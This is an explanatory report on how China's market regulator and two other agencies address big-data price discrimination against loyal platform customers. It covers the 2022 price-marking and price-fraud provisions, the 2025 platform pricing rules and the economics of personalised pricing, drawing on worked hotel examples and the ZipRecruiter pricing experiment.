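# SAMR's rules against big-data price discrimination on Chinese platforms

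## What the practice is, who regulates prices, and whether buyers are harmed

Big-data price discrimination means using customer data to charge some buyers, typically loyal ones, more than others for the same good or service without telling them. The Chinese name, 大数据杀熟, literally means using big data to "kill the familiar". The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which enforces China's price, consumer protection and competition law, regulates the practice mainly through the 2022 Provisions on clearly marked prices and price fraud, and the Internet Platform Pricing Behavior Rules (the 2025 Rules). SAMR issued the 2025 Rules with two other agencies in December 2025, and they took effect on 10 April 2026.

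Li Dexiang, a deputy to China's legislature, made a typical complaint during its 2026 session. He and his wife had bought tickets for the same flight and cabin at the same moment, on different phones, and paid different prices. In *算法个性化定价规制的逻辑转换* (2026), the legal scholar Wang Xiaoye cites the case as an example of what Chinese lawyers have in mind when they argue about algorithms and prices.

Many price differences do not depend on who the buyer is. Dynamic pricing, for example, changes a price over time with supply and demand. According to Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*, Uber and Lyft calculate fares from the length of the trip, current supply and demand, and the wait for a car. Two people requesting the same trip from the same place at the same time should therefore see the same fare. The fare becomes personal only if the company also factors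 in an estimate of how much a particular rider would pay for a shorter wait.

Economists follow Arthur Pigou in dividing price discrimination proper into three degrees. In the first degree, the seller knows the highest price each buyer would accept, called their willingness to pay, and charges it. Wang gives the example of American shops before price tags, where a clerk watched a customer handle a shirt and judged how badly he wanted it. In the second degree, the seller offers everyone the same menu and lets them choose, as with a lower unit price for buying three bottles of shampoo. In the third degree, the price depends on whether the buyer belongs to a recognisable group, such as students, who get cheap rail tickets. Wang notes that the second and third degrees are common and generally lawful.

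Personalised pricing sets a price by what the seller knows or infers about the individual buyer. Jiao Haitao (2025), in *算法个性化定价的反垄断法立场与分析路径*, places it close to first-degree price discrimination, though a seller may in practice price small groups instead of individuals. Group and individual pricing are hard to separate, because a group defined by enough shared traits ends up with one member. Personalised pricing becomes big-data price discrimination when the seller secretly charges loyal customers more than others.

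### From collected data to a personal price

Wang describes three steps. A company first collects and stores data such as browsing history, past purchases and social activity. It then sorts people by age, region, search terms, lifestyle and likely income. Finally, it estimates how sensitive they are to price and tailors its marketing and prices accordingly.

The last step is a piece of statistics, and an American experiment gives an unusually full public account of it. Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, worked with ZipRecruiter, a recruitment site that charges employers a monthly fee. New employers described themselves and their vacancies when they registered. The two economists took twelve of those answers (job category, state, benefits offered and so on) and coded them as 133 yes-or-no variables. Because ZipRecruiter had quoted prices at random to thousands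 of employers, they could estimate the probability that an employer with a given set of answers *x* would buy at a given price *p*. The personal price is the *p* that maximises

(*p* − *c*) × P(buy | *p*, *x*)

where *c* is the cost of serving one more customer, close to zero for ZipRecruiter. A higher price earns more on each sale and loses more sales, and the balance falls at a different point for each kind of customer.

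Jiao points out that a seller can discriminate without listing different prices for the same product, either by varying the discounts, which buyers find harder to compare, or by steering some users towards more expensive products in the search results.

Platforms target loyal users mostly because they know them best. According to Wang, the more data a seller has on a buyer, the more it can learn about what that buyer is willing to pay, and sellers can seldom do this with new customers. Estimates for Netflix by the economist Benjamin Shiller suggest how much behavioural data adds. Dubé and Misra cite his figure that demographic data alone would have raised profits by 0.8%, and Su and Li (2026), in *Consumer Fairness Concerns and Price Discrimination of Two-Sided Platforms*, cite a later estimate that browsing data would raise revenue by about 13%. ZipRecruiter was able to tailor prices to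 completely new customers, but only because they had filled in a form first.

Loyalty itself may also suggest that a customer will accept a higher price, since people who book out of habit tend not to compare prices. The commentator 听风译码 (2026) reports in *携程认了51亿罚单，但杀熟的算法还在替你定价* that in July 2026 the Shanghai consumer council accused the travel platform Ctrip of setting higher prices for long-standing customers with firm travel needs and little sensitivity to price. Jiao describes how regular customers can also end up paying more than newcomers without any increase in their own price, when a platform offers a lower price to attract a rival's customers and keeps charging its own the normal one.

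### The agencies and the ranks of their rules

Three agencies share responsibility for platform prices. SAMR and the local market regulators inspect, investigate and fine companies. SAMR also enforces competition law, and in July 2026 it took 5.179 billion yuan from Ctrip in fines and confiscated income for abusing a dominant position. Ma Xiaohua (2026), in *罚了携程51亿后，市场监管总局又盯上了这杆秤*, reports that SAMR ordered the company to stop exclusive deals and "lowest price on the web" demands, both of which affect hotels more directly than guests. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, makes price policy. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and data, including the algorithms platforms use.

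China's legal rules are ranked, and a lower rule must not contradict a higher one. Laws, such as the Price Law, come from the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee. Below them are the administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, followed by departmental rules, which ministries and agencies issue to fill in the detail. SAMR's *明码标价和禁止价格欺诈规定* (2022), the 2022 Provisions, are a departmental rule based on the Price Law and a State Council regulation about penalties for price violations. Agencies can also issue departmental rules jointly, as SAMR and the CAC did with *网络交易平台规则监督管理办法* (2025), which governs how platforms write and apply their own terms and leaves each agency to supervise within its own duties. Normative documents, such as notices and opinions, rank below departmental rules, and agencies issue them without the formal procedure for rules. Guidance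 is weaker still. Anhui's provincial regulator states in its compliance guide for online sellers, *网络交易经营行为合规指引* (2024), that laws, regulations and rules override the guide and that it is not a basis for enforcement.

### One hotel room, two buyers

Whether personalized prices harm buyers depends on what the seller would have charged otherwise. For example, a hotel room might cost 200 yuan to supply, and two buyers, A and B, might each want a room. B would pay up to 500 yuan.

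Suppose A would pay 900 yuan. If the platform must charge both buyers the same price, it can sell to both at 500 for a profit of 600, or to A alone at 900 for a profit of 700. It chooses 900, and B doesn't buy. With personal prices, it charges A 900 and B 500, for a profit of 1,000.

Now suppose A would pay only 700. Selling to both at 500 still makes 600, while selling to A alone makes 500. The best single price is therefore 500, which gives A a surplus of 200, the difference between the most A would have paid and the price. With personal prices, the platform gets that 200 instead, and nothing else changes.

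| | A would pay 900 | A would pay 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single price | 900 | 500 |
| Surplus: platform, A, B | 700, 0, 0 | 600, 200, 0 |
| Personal prices: A, B | 900, 500 | 700, 500 |
| Surplus: platform, A, B | 1,000, 0, 0 | 800, 0, 0 |

Personal pricing brings in a buyer whom the single price would have kept out if A's limit is above 800 yuan. Below that, it only shifts money between buyers and the seller.

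This example illustrates the economists' case for the practice, but it also shows an obvious weakness in that case. B gets a room in the first column but gains nothing from it. The Sling makes the same point about a shopper who would pay at most $2.65 for a dozen eggs. If the eggs cost $2.65, the shopper is no better off buying them than keeping the money.

In Jiao's account, buyers keep a little of the surplus. A sensible seller prices slightly below its estimate of what a buyer would pay, because a buyer charged exactly their limit may not bother to buy. Someone who would pay 10 yuan might be shown a price of 9.5. If the hotel also takes 5% off, A pays 855 yuan and B pays 475 in the first case, and their joint surplus is 70 yuan, compared with nothing under the single price. In the second case, A pays 665 yuan instead of the single price of 500, and the buyers' joint surplus falls from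 200 yuan to 60.

Economists call these two forces the appropriation effect and the market expansion effect. Jiao calls the overall effect ambiguous because which force is larger depends on demand and market structure. Both can operate at once. In one of Jiao's examples, five buyers would pay at most 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 yuan. At a single price of 8 yuan, the last two don't buy. At personal prices half a yuan below each buyer's limit, all five buy, but their total surplus falls from 3 yuan to 2.5.

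Jiao concludes that a blanket ban under competition law would be a mistake. The authorities should consider the effect on buyers as a whole, case by case, and intervene where a dominant company plainly exploits those willing to pay most or uses its prices to squeeze out rivals. To identify exploitation, Jiao suggests starting with the single price the company would have charged, allowing it to recover the profit it gives up on its cheaper sales, and treating only prices above that level as excessive. In the hotel example, this test permits A's 900 but treats A's 700 as excessive, which is the right result if what matters is how much money buyers lose. The test is hard to apply because nobody outside the platform can observe that single price, and the platform itself may never have worked it out.

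Competition law also applies only to dominant companies, but even quite small companies can use data to set individual prices. In November 2024 the Supreme People's Court rejected a competition claim against the ride-hailing company Didi, partly because the plaintiff had not proved that Didi was dominant. The court added that claims might still be possible under consumer protection or e-commerce law. Jiao interprets the case as marking the boundary between competition law and these other laws.

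### The ZipRecruiter prices

Dubé and Misra's experiment is the best evidence on which column of the table real markets resemble, and both sides of the dispute use it.

Between 28 August and 29 September 2015, ZipRecruiter quoted 7,867 prospective customers one of ten monthly prices at random, from $19 to $399. The usual price was $99. Doubling it to $199 reduced sign-ups by only a quarter, so the company had been undercharging nearly everyone. The economists used these data to calculate a best single price of $327 and personalized prices from $126 to $6,292. They predicted revenue per prospective customer of about $25 at the old price, $39 at $327 and $47 with personalized prices.

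In a second experiment that autumn, ZipRecruiter tested personal prices on 5,315 small employers. Some saw $99, some saw $249, and about half saw a personal price capped at $499. Revenue per prospect was $22.57, $37.79 and $41.59 respectively. The gain from raising the price from $99 to $249 is statistically significant. The further gain from personal prices narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.069), so the experiment is much better evidence that ZipRecruiter was charging too little than that it needed a different price for each customer.

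The often-quoted result is that 63% of customers would pay less under personal pricing, but that means less than $327. Every modelled personal price was above the $99 that ZipRecruiter had been charging, so employers who remembered that price would be unlikely to feel they had gained. The $327 baseline is still defensible, because a company that experiments with its prices will raise them sooner or later, and ZipRecruiter did move to $249 soon afterwards.

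Customers as a group did not gain either. Compared with the $327 price, their modelled surplus fell by 25%, from about $95 to $71 per prospect, while revenue rose by less than $8. Total surplus therefore fell, which cannot happen in the hotel table because the platform there knows exactly what A will pay. Real platforms have to estimate this. If the hotel platform guessed 950 yuan when A would pay only 900, A would leave and 700 yuan of surplus would be lost. In the modelled market, sign-ups did not rise to offset the loss, since about 12% of prospects would sign up under either scheme.

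With the $499 ceiling, the loss in customers' surplus shrinks to about 2%. On measures that give extra weight to the buyers with least to gain, even the uncapped personal prices do better than charging everyone $327, partly because the lower prices tended to go to smaller firms. It is unclear how far these results apply to Chinese travellers. ZipRecruiter's customers were businesses, and all of them were new, so the experiment did not test how "familiar" customers fare.

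### Secrecy and fair dealing

Wang gives little weight to the claim that 60% of buyers benefit. She dismisses it as the output of a model rather than real practice, which is a little unfair because the experiment charged real prices to thousands of firms. Her other objection is harder to answer. Even if 60% do pay less, she argues, the other 40% will feel strongly that the seller has treated them unfairly, and other buyers' savings don't lessen that complaint.

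Her first argument concerns transparency. People accept discounted tickets for pensioners because anyone can see who gets them and why. Outsiders cannot trace who gains from an algorithmic price, so they cannot check whether richer buyers subsidise poorer ones. She cites Kant's principle that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if its maxim could not withstand being made public. Her second argument concerns fair dealing, to which buyers have a right under Chinese consumer law. The Price Law lists production costs and market supply and demand as the basic grounds for a price, but not a buyer's capacity to pay. She also expects competition to suffer, because a seller who knows the most each customer will pay has less reason to attract customers with better offers.

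Hotel guest A, who is willing to pay 900, pays that price with or without personalized pricing and so loses no money. In Wang's view, the platform has still wronged A, because guest B got the same room for 500 and A had no way to find out. Wang and the economists disagree about whether this counts as harm, and another pricing experiment would not resolve the disagreement.

Wang's two arguments call for different remedies, though. A notice on the page is enough if the wrong lies in secrecy, but not if it lies in charging unequal prices. Wang is nearer the first position, since she calls personalised pricing an innovation that has to be transparent. Despite the disagreement about surplus, Jiao takes a similar position. Both would have companies disclose at least that a price is personalised. Fuller disclosure would cover the main factors behind the price, and the fullest would cover what other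 people pay. Jiao also wants buyers to be able to opt out of personalised pricing altogether. The test in the 2025 Rules is likewise whether the consumer knew.

Disclosure can change the prices themselves. In Su and Li's model, a buyer who pays more than others suffers an extra loss equal to γ times the difference, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the buyer minds the unfairness. If γ is 0.5 and A learns that B is paying 500 yuan, the most A will pay falls from 900 yuan to about 767, because A's resentment at that price is equivalent to losing another 133 yuan. The platform still earns more with personal prices than with one price (867 yuan against 700), but it takes less from A than before. Su and Li also find that a platform with more to earn from its sellers discriminates less, since it also loses sellers' fees when angry buyers leave. A platform can avoid these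 constraints if it keeps buyers from learning about the price difference, so Wang's objection to secrecy does have some economic basis.

### Equal prices and tacit collusion

The hotel example has only one platform, so it can't show a possible drawback of banning unequal prices outright. Xiao Lei, Pin Gao and Zongsen Yang argue in *The Dark Side of Algorithms*, a 2024 HKU Business School column, that enforced price equality can feed tacit collusion, where competitors keep prices high without agreeing to. A company that may discriminate can offer a price cut only to its rival's customers. One that must treat everybody equally has to give its own customers the cut too, so undercutting costs more and the high price is easier to sustain. *Fighting Collusion by Permitting Price Discrimination*, a theoretical paper with two firms and two groups of consumers, reaches the compatible result that firms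 must value future profits more highly to sustain collusion when they may discriminate than when they must charge one price.

The column's real-world evidence comes from Britain. From 2022 the Financial Conduct Authority barred insurers from charging renewing home and motor customers more than new ones, and premiums soon made their biggest monthly jump in more than eight years. This is suggestive at best, because insurers that can no longer use renewals to fund cheap introductory offers will raise introductory prices even without colluding.

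The three researchers also think that a ban on price discrimination often helps consumers and makes collusion harder when competing products are very similar. Insurance policies differ between companies, but several travel platforms usually list the same hotel room. Their warning therefore applies least to online travel, where Wang reports that complaints are especially widespread. In markets where products differ, they would restrict price discrimination without banning it, or enforce equal pricing only at random. 凤凰网's *市场监管总局盯上“全网最低价”，平台这些做法要被查了* (2026) reports that, at a press conference on 2 December 2026, SAMR named collusion through algorithms among the platform practices it intends to pursue under competition law.

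## Price marking and price fraud under the 2022 Provisions

SAMR issued the 2022 Provisions in April 2022 to replace a 2000 rule on marking prices and a 2001 rule on price fraud, and they still cover those two subjects. Sellers must display their prices, and the displayed information must be true. The Provisions do not mention "big-data price discrimination" or the broader term "price discrimination", and they do not address whether a seller may show different people different prices. They apply to a secret personal price only if the platform displayed it incompletely or falsely. The 2025 Rules, which are valid for five years according to China Policy's *Beijing releases new rules to regulate internet platform pricing behaviour*, expressly ban big-data price discrimination.

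### What sellers must show

Article 2 defines clear price marking as publicly displaying prices and related information, as the law requires, when selling or buying goods or providing services. Online sellers do this with text or images on the page.

Article 6 requires sellers who charge different prices under different trading conditions to state each condition and its price. A hotel that charges 700 yuan for a non-refundable booking and 800 for a refundable one must show both terms and both prices. Article 8 prohibits sellers from charging more than the marked price or collecting unmarked fees. If an app shows 900 yuan and the bill comes to 930 because of an unmarked service fee, the seller has broken Article 8.

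No article of the 2022 Provisions requires two people who open the same page to see the same price. The Provisions allow electronic tags and any other effective form of marking, and an app, unlike a paper tag, can show each customer a different price. A regulator could argue that the word "publicly" in Article 2 rules out personal prices altogether, but the argument would depend heavily on that one word.

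### What counts as price fraud

Price fraud, also defined in Article 2, means using false or misleading price methods to induce consumers or other businesses to trade. The Chinese verb for "induce", 诱骗, implies luring someone by deception. The law firm CMS (2022) translates it as "seducing" in *关于明码标价和禁止价格欺诈规定的介绍*. The definition covers neither a false price that draws nobody into a deal nor a high price that the seller states honestly.

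Article 19 of the 2022 Provisions lists eight forms of fraud:

1. falsely presenting a price as one that the government set or guided;
2. luring buyers with a low price and then charging a high one;
3. selling through false discounts, reductions or price comparisons;
4. using deceptive or misleading words, numbers, pictures or videos to show prices;
5. failing without good reason to honour a price promise in full;
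6. hiding or playing down price conditions unfavourable to the buyer, so as to lure them into the deal;
7. refusing to accept points, coupons or vouchers as agreed;
8. other price fraud.

Under Article 21, a seller is not liable for fraud under Article 19 if it has enough evidence to prove that it had no intent, if the buyer got a better price than the one advertised, or if the final discount differs slightly from the advertised one because of customary rounding. The first exception puts the burden of proof on the seller, so the regulator doesn't have to begin by proving intent.

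### Case (a): two users, two accurate prices

A hotel app shows a loyal user 900 yuan for a room and a new user 750 yuan for the same room, then charges each the price shown. Article 8 does not help the loyal user, because both users pay the marked price. The app also shows nothing false and does not lure anyone with a low price. The result would change if the app labelled the 900 yuan price "our lowest price", because the label would be untrue.

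The remaining question is whether being a loyal user is a "trading condition" under Article 6. The Provisions don't define the term, but there is a decent case for reading it widely. If a shop advertises a lower price for a customer's first order, "first order only" is plainly a condition that it has to state. An app that charges new users 750 and everyone else 900 is making the same offer without stating the condition. On this reading, it must show both prices and say who gets each.

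On a narrower reading, a trading condition is a term of the deal, such as quantity, payment method or cancellation rights, which a buyer can see and decide whether to meet. A platform's estimate of what somebody will pay is not such a term. The narrow reading also fits prices set by a statistical model better. ZipRecruiter's personal prices depended on 133 variables, and no page could list every combination with its price. Article 6 may therefore cover a simple scheme with one price for new customers and another for regular ones, but it gets harder to apply as prices become more individual, which is a flaw if the aim is to control personalised pricing.

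Regulators also have reason to be careful with the wide reading. China's price penalty rules, the *价格违法行为行政处罚规定*, treat unequal prices as discrimination only between buyers with equal trading conditions. If loyalty is a trading condition, the two hotel guests traded under different conditions, and the platform could use that difference to defend itself against a charge of discrimination. The wide reading would also do little for the loyal user, because the app would have to disclose the two prices but could keep charging them.

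### Case (b): a discount from 1,100 yuan

Article 16 of the 2022 Provisions requires any price that a seller uses for comparison to be true and accurate. If the seller gives no details of the comparison price, it also can't exceed the lowest price at which the seller actually sold the item at the same place of business in the seven days before the comparison. If the seller made no sale in those seven days, the ceiling is the price of the last sale before the comparison. Suppose the loyal user sees "was 1,100, now 880" with no details of the 1,100, and the lowest price at which the seller sold the room in the past seven days was 800. The 1,100 breaks the rule because it is higher than 800.

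Here the ceiling is 800 yuan, so the "was" price is 300 yuan too high. The sale price, advertised as a 20% discount, is 10% above the lowest recent sale. The seller has broken Article 16 and has probably also committed fraud through a false price comparison, the third form in Article 19.

The seven-day ceiling does not apply if the seller explains where the 1,100 comes from, for example by stating that it was the rate over the October holiday. The Provisions do not specify how much detail is enough, but the explanation must be true. Article 17 also bars sellers from briefly raising a price without good reason in order to discount from it, and from using a baseless or non-comparable price. A seller can also compare its price with the manufacturer's suggested price, but must label the suggested price as such. Hotels pose a further difficulty because a seller could argue that a room last Tuesday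 and a room next Saturday are different services.

Personal pricing makes the ceiling on "was" prices stricter, because Article 16 doesn't limit the comparison to sales to similar customers. If the seller sold the room to even one new customer for 800, it can't show a regular customer an unexplained "was" price above 800 for the next week. But it can comply by deleting "was 1,100" and still charging that customer 880, which removes the false discount without making the prices equal.

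### Case (c): a lower price on the home page

Article 20 forbids online sellers to show a lower price on the home page, or in another prominent place, than on the detail page. A seller that shows 750 yuan on the home page and 900 yuan on the detail page violates this rule, even if the buyer notices the difference before paying. The defences in Article 21 cover only fraud under Article 19, so on the wording of the 2022 Provisions, a seller can't avoid liability under Article 20 by proving that it had no intent.

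A platform that personalises prices could easily create the mismatch by accident, for example by showing everyone the same price on the home page and calculating a personal one only when a user opens the listing. But a platform that personalises both pages consistently avoids the problem, and the loyal user sees 900 on both.

Article 20 also bans online sellers from running a promotion on terms that differ from those they announced. Platform operators must not use technical means to force merchants into false or misleading price displays.

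### The argument that secrecy is itself fraud

Cases (b) and (c) involve visible errors that a regulator can capture in a screenshot. Case (a) is the one that people usually complain about, and to bring it under the 2022 Provisions a regulator would have to argue that the secrecy alone makes the price fraudulent. The argument needs four premises:

1. An app that shows a price without comment leads the buyer to think that this is the ordinary price of the room.
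2. That impression is false or misleading, because the platform chose the 900 for this user and sells the same room to others for 750.
3. The impression induced the buyer to trade.
4. The platform intended this, or at least cannot prove that it didn't.

If all four hold, the platform has used a misleading price method to induce a trade, which is what Article 2 prohibits.

The first premise depends on what buyers believe. TechNode cites a 2019 survey in which 88% of respondents believed that online platforms use customer data to make people pay as much as possible. A platform could argue that such customers don't assume everyone is offered the price they see. This isn't a very attractive defence, and being suspicious of platforms in general is different from knowing that this room costs you 150 yuan more.

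The second premise is the weakest. Silence misleads people only if they could expect the seller to speak, and no article obliges a seller to tell one buyer what another paid. The closest thing to such a duty is the sixth form of fraud, hiding an unfavourable price condition. A typical case is a restaurant that advertises a dish at 20% off and mentions only at the till that the discount requires a minimum spend. That condition changes the price that attracted the customer. In case (a), the 900 yuan price has no conditions, and the app conceals a better offer to somebody else. To fit the sixth form, a regulator would have to treat "regular customers pay more" as a price condition, which raises the dispute over Article 6 again. The catch-all eighth form doesn't solve this either, because the conduct must still meet the definition in Article 2.

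The third premise holds for only some buyers. In Su and Li's model, a loyal user who learns of the 150-yuan gap suffers an extra loss of 75 yuan if γ (how much the buyer minds unfairness) is 0.5. Only a user whose maximum price is between 900 and 975 yuan would buy without knowing about the gap but refuse after learning of it. This group is small, but the model leaves out the most obvious reaction, looking for the 750-yuan price elsewhere. Liu Kai (2023) argues in *价格行为规制的法理逻辑* that ordinary price discrimination usually needs no state intervention because buyers can compare prices and go to a competitor, but that big-data pricing does harm by making this comparison difficult.

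The fourth premise is stronger, given the burden of proof in Article 21. A platform that set its model to maximise revenue from each user would find it hard to prove lack of intent by arguing that the model learned to charge regular customers more without an employee's instruction.

Another objection is that the Price Law lists fraud and price discrimination as separate wrongs. If every secret price difference were fraud, the rule on discrimination would be largely unnecessary for secret pricing. This objection is not decisive, because the two wrongs can overlap. But Liu, who wants the state to act against big-data pricing, would clarify the limits of fraud and extend the rule on discrimination to new kinds of business, rather than expand the definition of fraud to cover the practice. He also warns against inferring a violation merely because buyers paid different prices.

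On balance, the argument fails for case (a) because its second premise depends on a duty to disclose that the Provisions do not clearly impose. Article 3's general principle that sellers must be open, fair and honest does not solve this, because no penalty article covers a breach of Article 3 alone. The argument is much stronger if the platform makes any claim about the price.

### Penalties and leniency

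The 2022 Provisions set no fines of their own for most violations. Article 22 refers breaches of the marking rules to the Price Law and the price penalty rules. Article 23 adds the Anti-Unfair Competition Law and the E-Commerce Law for false comparisons, fraud and the online-seller violations. Changhao (2025) explains in *Translation* that Article 40 of the Price Law provides for confiscating unlawful gains and allows a fine of up to five times their amount. In serious cases, the authorities can also suspend the business or revoke its licence.

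The Provisions' own fines are small and apply to platforms and other operators of trading venues. A platform that ignores merchants' violations or forces merchants to join price promotions can be fined up to 30,000 yuan, or between 30,000 and 100,000 yuan in serious cases, unless a higher law provides otherwise. The same amounts apply to a platform that gives merchants a price template that breaks the rules.

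Under Article 26, a seller that voluntarily undoes or reduces the harm and promptly refunds overpayments gets a lighter penalty. A minor violation carries no penalty if the seller corrects it in time and it did no actual harm. The regulator may choose to waive the penalty for a first violation with slight consequences.

### The July 2021 draft penalty rules

Nine months before issuing the 2022 Provisions, SAMR proposed a much more direct rule against big-data price discrimination. Global Times' *Big data-enabled price discrimination in China's regulatory crosshairs* (2021) reported that SAMR published a draft revision of the price penalty rules on 2 July 2021, with comments open until 2 August. According to Asian Legal Business, one clause would have required a warning for e-commerce platforms that used big-data analysis or algorithms to set different prices for the same product or service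 under equal trading conditions. The platforms could also have been fined 0.1% to 0.5% of the previous year's total sales.

The clause would have filled a large gap, because Article 4 of the penalty rules in force punishes price discrimination only against other businesses and does not protect an overcharged hotel guest. Price discrimination against consumers was only partly illegal in China, although TechNode writes that price discrimination was already illegal there. The draft would also have applied to platforms without a dominant market position, which competition law does not cover.

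The proposed fines were also much larger. Where there are no unlawful gains, the existing fine for discrimination against businesses is 100,000 to 1 million yuan. Under the draft, a company with Meituan's 2020 revenue, which Asian Legal Business gives as 114.8 billion yuan, would face a fine of about 115 to 574 million yuan. Basing the fine on sales also means the regulator doesn't have to calculate how much a platform gained by charging personalized prices, which would require knowing the single price it would otherwise have charged.

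The draft would also have raised the penalties for price fraud. Sellers with no unlawful gains would have faced fines of 1% to 10% of their sales during the violation. The draft capped fines at 10% of the previous year's sales.

There is no sign that the draft ever took effect. The copy of the penalty rules on the Chongqing market regulator's website lists December 2010 as the latest revision. The State Council made all three listed revisions, so SAMR could not have completed the draft revision alone.

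Part of the idea returned in July 2025, when the NDRC and SAMR published draft amendments to the Price Law. In Changhao's translation, the article on unfair pricing prohibits price discrimination against consumers as well as businesses with the same trading conditions, and bars sellers from using data and algorithms to commit any of the listed violations. The article still lists fraud and discrimination separately. The draft also raises the penalties for breaking the price-marking rules.

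全国人大常委会 (2026), the Standing Committee of the national legislature, listed the amendment for a first reading in 2026. The State Council approved a draft in principle on 16 October and decided to submit it to the Standing Committee, as 第一财经 reported in *国常会* (2026). The main political motive for the amendment seems to be worry about prices that are too low. *依法依规治理低价无序竞争* (2026), an Economic Daily commentary from 11 November, still describes the amendment as a draft. It discusses below-cost selling and platforms that force merchants to match the lowest price, but does not mention overcharging regular customers.

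## The ban on hidden price differences in the 2025 Rules

Article 15 of the 2025 Rules bans hidden price differences. It covers the case that the 2022 Provisions miss, in which a hotel app accurately shows a loyal guest a price of 900 yuan and a new guest a price of 750 yuan for the same room.

### From the draft to the final text

The NDRC, SAMR and the CAC took public comments on a draft of the Rules from 23 August to 22 September 2025. They published the final text, dated 9 December, on 20 December, and it is valid for five years from 10 April 2026. According to Zhitong Finance's *Relevant responsible comrades from the National Development and Reform Commission answer questions* (2025), the agencies left time between publication and the effective date so that the main platforms could check their practices against the Rules item by item.

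The ban became stricter between the draft and the final version. The draft, as the NDRC described it in GMT8 Press' *Officials from the National Development and Reform Commission answer questions from journalists* (2025), prohibited hidden price differences only where the seller had no "legitimate reason". The final Article 15, quoted in PPC Land's *China mandates new rules targeting platform pricing and behavioral tracking compliance*, has no such exception. It also refers to Article 9 of the State Council's 2024 regulations on consumer protection, which has no such exception either. The exception was probably removed to match those regulations, since the NDRC said in answers to reporters, reposted by Zhitong Finance, that the agencies had compared the draft with them and other laws. Under the final text, a platform can't defend a secret price difference by arguing that it had a good reason,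 and has to show that one of the elements of the ban is missing.

The 2025 Rules look more like a normative document than a departmental rule, which ranks one step higher, although 环球网's *向平台价格“内卷”说“不”* (2026) calls them the first departmental rule to expressly ban big-data price discrimination. Ministries issue departmental rules by numbered order, as SAMR did with the 2022 Provisions. The 2025 Rules instead have an expiry date and an NDRC document number of the kind used for normative documents. Their rank may explain why the agencies tied the ban to a State Council regulation, whose legal force can support it.

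Most of the other articles concern merchants and ordinary price display. Platforms must not force merchants to cut prices, match the lowest price on other channels or turn on automatic price matching. They must consult merchants for at least seven days before changing fees. Neither platforms nor merchants may sell below cost to drive out competitors, though they may mark down fresh or seasonal goods, and a service that has long been free to users may be exempt. Sellers must remind consumers before each automatic renewal and make it easy to cancel. Other articles prohibit collusion and repeat much of the 2022 Provisions on price fraud. Allen & Gledhill's *China’s new internet platform pricing rules* (2026) treats all of the Rules as part of a campaign against "involution", the Chinese term for ruinous competition, so the agencies' main concern was not the overcharging of regular customers.

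### The six elements of the ban

Article 15 applies to platform operators and merchants alike. A seller breaks it only if all of the following are true:

1. the prices or charging standards differ;
2. the good or service is the same;
3. the trading conditions are equal;
4. the difference rests on information such as willingness to pay, ability to pay, preferences or habits;
5. the seller uses data, algorithms, platform rules or other means to set it;
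6. consumers do not know.

The ban does not require dominance, intent or actual loss, and the buyer who pays more does not have to be a regular customer. It also covers an app that secretly charges newcomers extra, and one that secretly offers a cheap room to somebody who could not otherwise afford it, although economists would count that sale as a gain.

Four cases show how the elements work. In the first, a hotel app takes 150 yuan off a 900-yuan room for first-time customers and doesn't tell anyone else. In the second, the app advertises a membership that costs 98 yuan a year and gives 10% off, so members pay 810 yuan for the room. In the third, which resembles the complaint by the legislator Li Dexiang, two phones show 1,000 and 1,120 yuan for the same flight and cabin at the same moment, with no explanation. In the fourth, a ride-hailing app charges 45 yuan in the rain for a ride that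 normally costs 30, and shows the surcharge and the reason for it.

| | Secret new-customer coupon | Paid membership | Two phones, one flight | Ride in the rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices differ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same good or service | Yes | Yes | If the ticket terms match | Arguable |
| Equal trading conditions | Probably | No | Probably | No |
| Based on willingness to pay, habits, etc. | Probably | No | Depends on the cause | No |
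| Data, algorithms, rules or other means | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consumers do not know | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Article 15 | Probably broken | Not broken | Broken if personal data caused the gap | Not broken |

How the price is set hardly matters, because "other means" could cover even a merchant who quotes regular customers a higher price by hand. Each of the ban's other elements excludes some cases.

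A "charging standard" is the basis on which a seller calculates a charge. Two ride-hailing passengers who travel different distances pay different fares under the same standard. If the app charges one of them a higher rate per kilometre because of her past spending, the standards differ. Comparing the rates is therefore more useful than comparing the fares.

Flights make it hardest to tell whether two buyers were offered the same service. Two tickets in the same cabin can have different refund or baggage terms, and an airline may sell its seats in batches at rising fares, so the last cheap seat can sell between one search and the next. Li and his wife bought at the same moment, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

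This element also lets platforms avoid the ban through the steering that Jiao describes. If the app puts a 900-yuan hotel at the top of the loyal guest's results and a 750-yuan hotel at the top of the new guest's, it has not charged them different prices for the same room. Article 13 of the 2025 Rules requires platforms to label paid search results as advertising and to explain their ranking rules to merchants. The loyal guest would not learn from either disclosure that the app had ranked the hotels by what she was likely to spend.

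### Equal trading conditions

Trading conditions are the facts about a sale that could justify a different price. A broader reading of the term narrows the ban. If a previous booking counts as a trading condition, Article 15 doesn't protect repeat guests.

Competition law offers the best available definition of "the same conditions". In its 2021 guidelines on platforms, *国务院反垄断委员会关于平台经济领域的反垄断指南*, the State Council's Anti-Monopoly Committee treats conditions as the same when buyers do not differ in ways that materially affect the deal, such as in the security and cost of the transaction, the buyer's credit, the stage of trade or the duration of the deal. Under the guidelines, differences in private information, transaction history, individual preferences and consumption habits do not make the conditions different.

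Under this definition, the two hotel guests have equal trading conditions, because a first-time guest costs no less to accommodate. Which phone a passenger owns makes no difference to an airline either. A membership counts as a difference, because the member has paid 98 yuan and agreed to other terms. Rain also counts if it reduces the number of available drivers or slows trips.

The guidelines apply to dominant companies and do not bind anyone interpreting a pricing rule, but there is a good reason to follow them here. Article 15 prohibits basing prices on preferences and habits when conditions are equal. If a difference in habits made conditions unequal, the ban would never apply to prices based on habits.

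The main objection comes from Article 8 of the 2025 Rules, which requires sellers to publish their rules when they charge different prices to consumers with different trading conditions. Allen & Gledhill summarise this as different prices for different consumers. If Article 8 covers new-customer offers, as one would expect, then being new must be a trading condition. One could reconcile the two articles by treating "first booking only" as a condition once the app has announced it as a term of the offer, but not while it remains a hidden variable in a pricing model. This distinction is not explicit in either article.

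New-customer coupons also show the effect of removing "legitimate reason". The 2021 guidelines list offers to new users for a reasonable period as a possible justification for unequal treatment. Under the draft of the 2025 Rules, a platform could have used the same justification for an unannounced coupon, but the final text requires it to announce the coupon.

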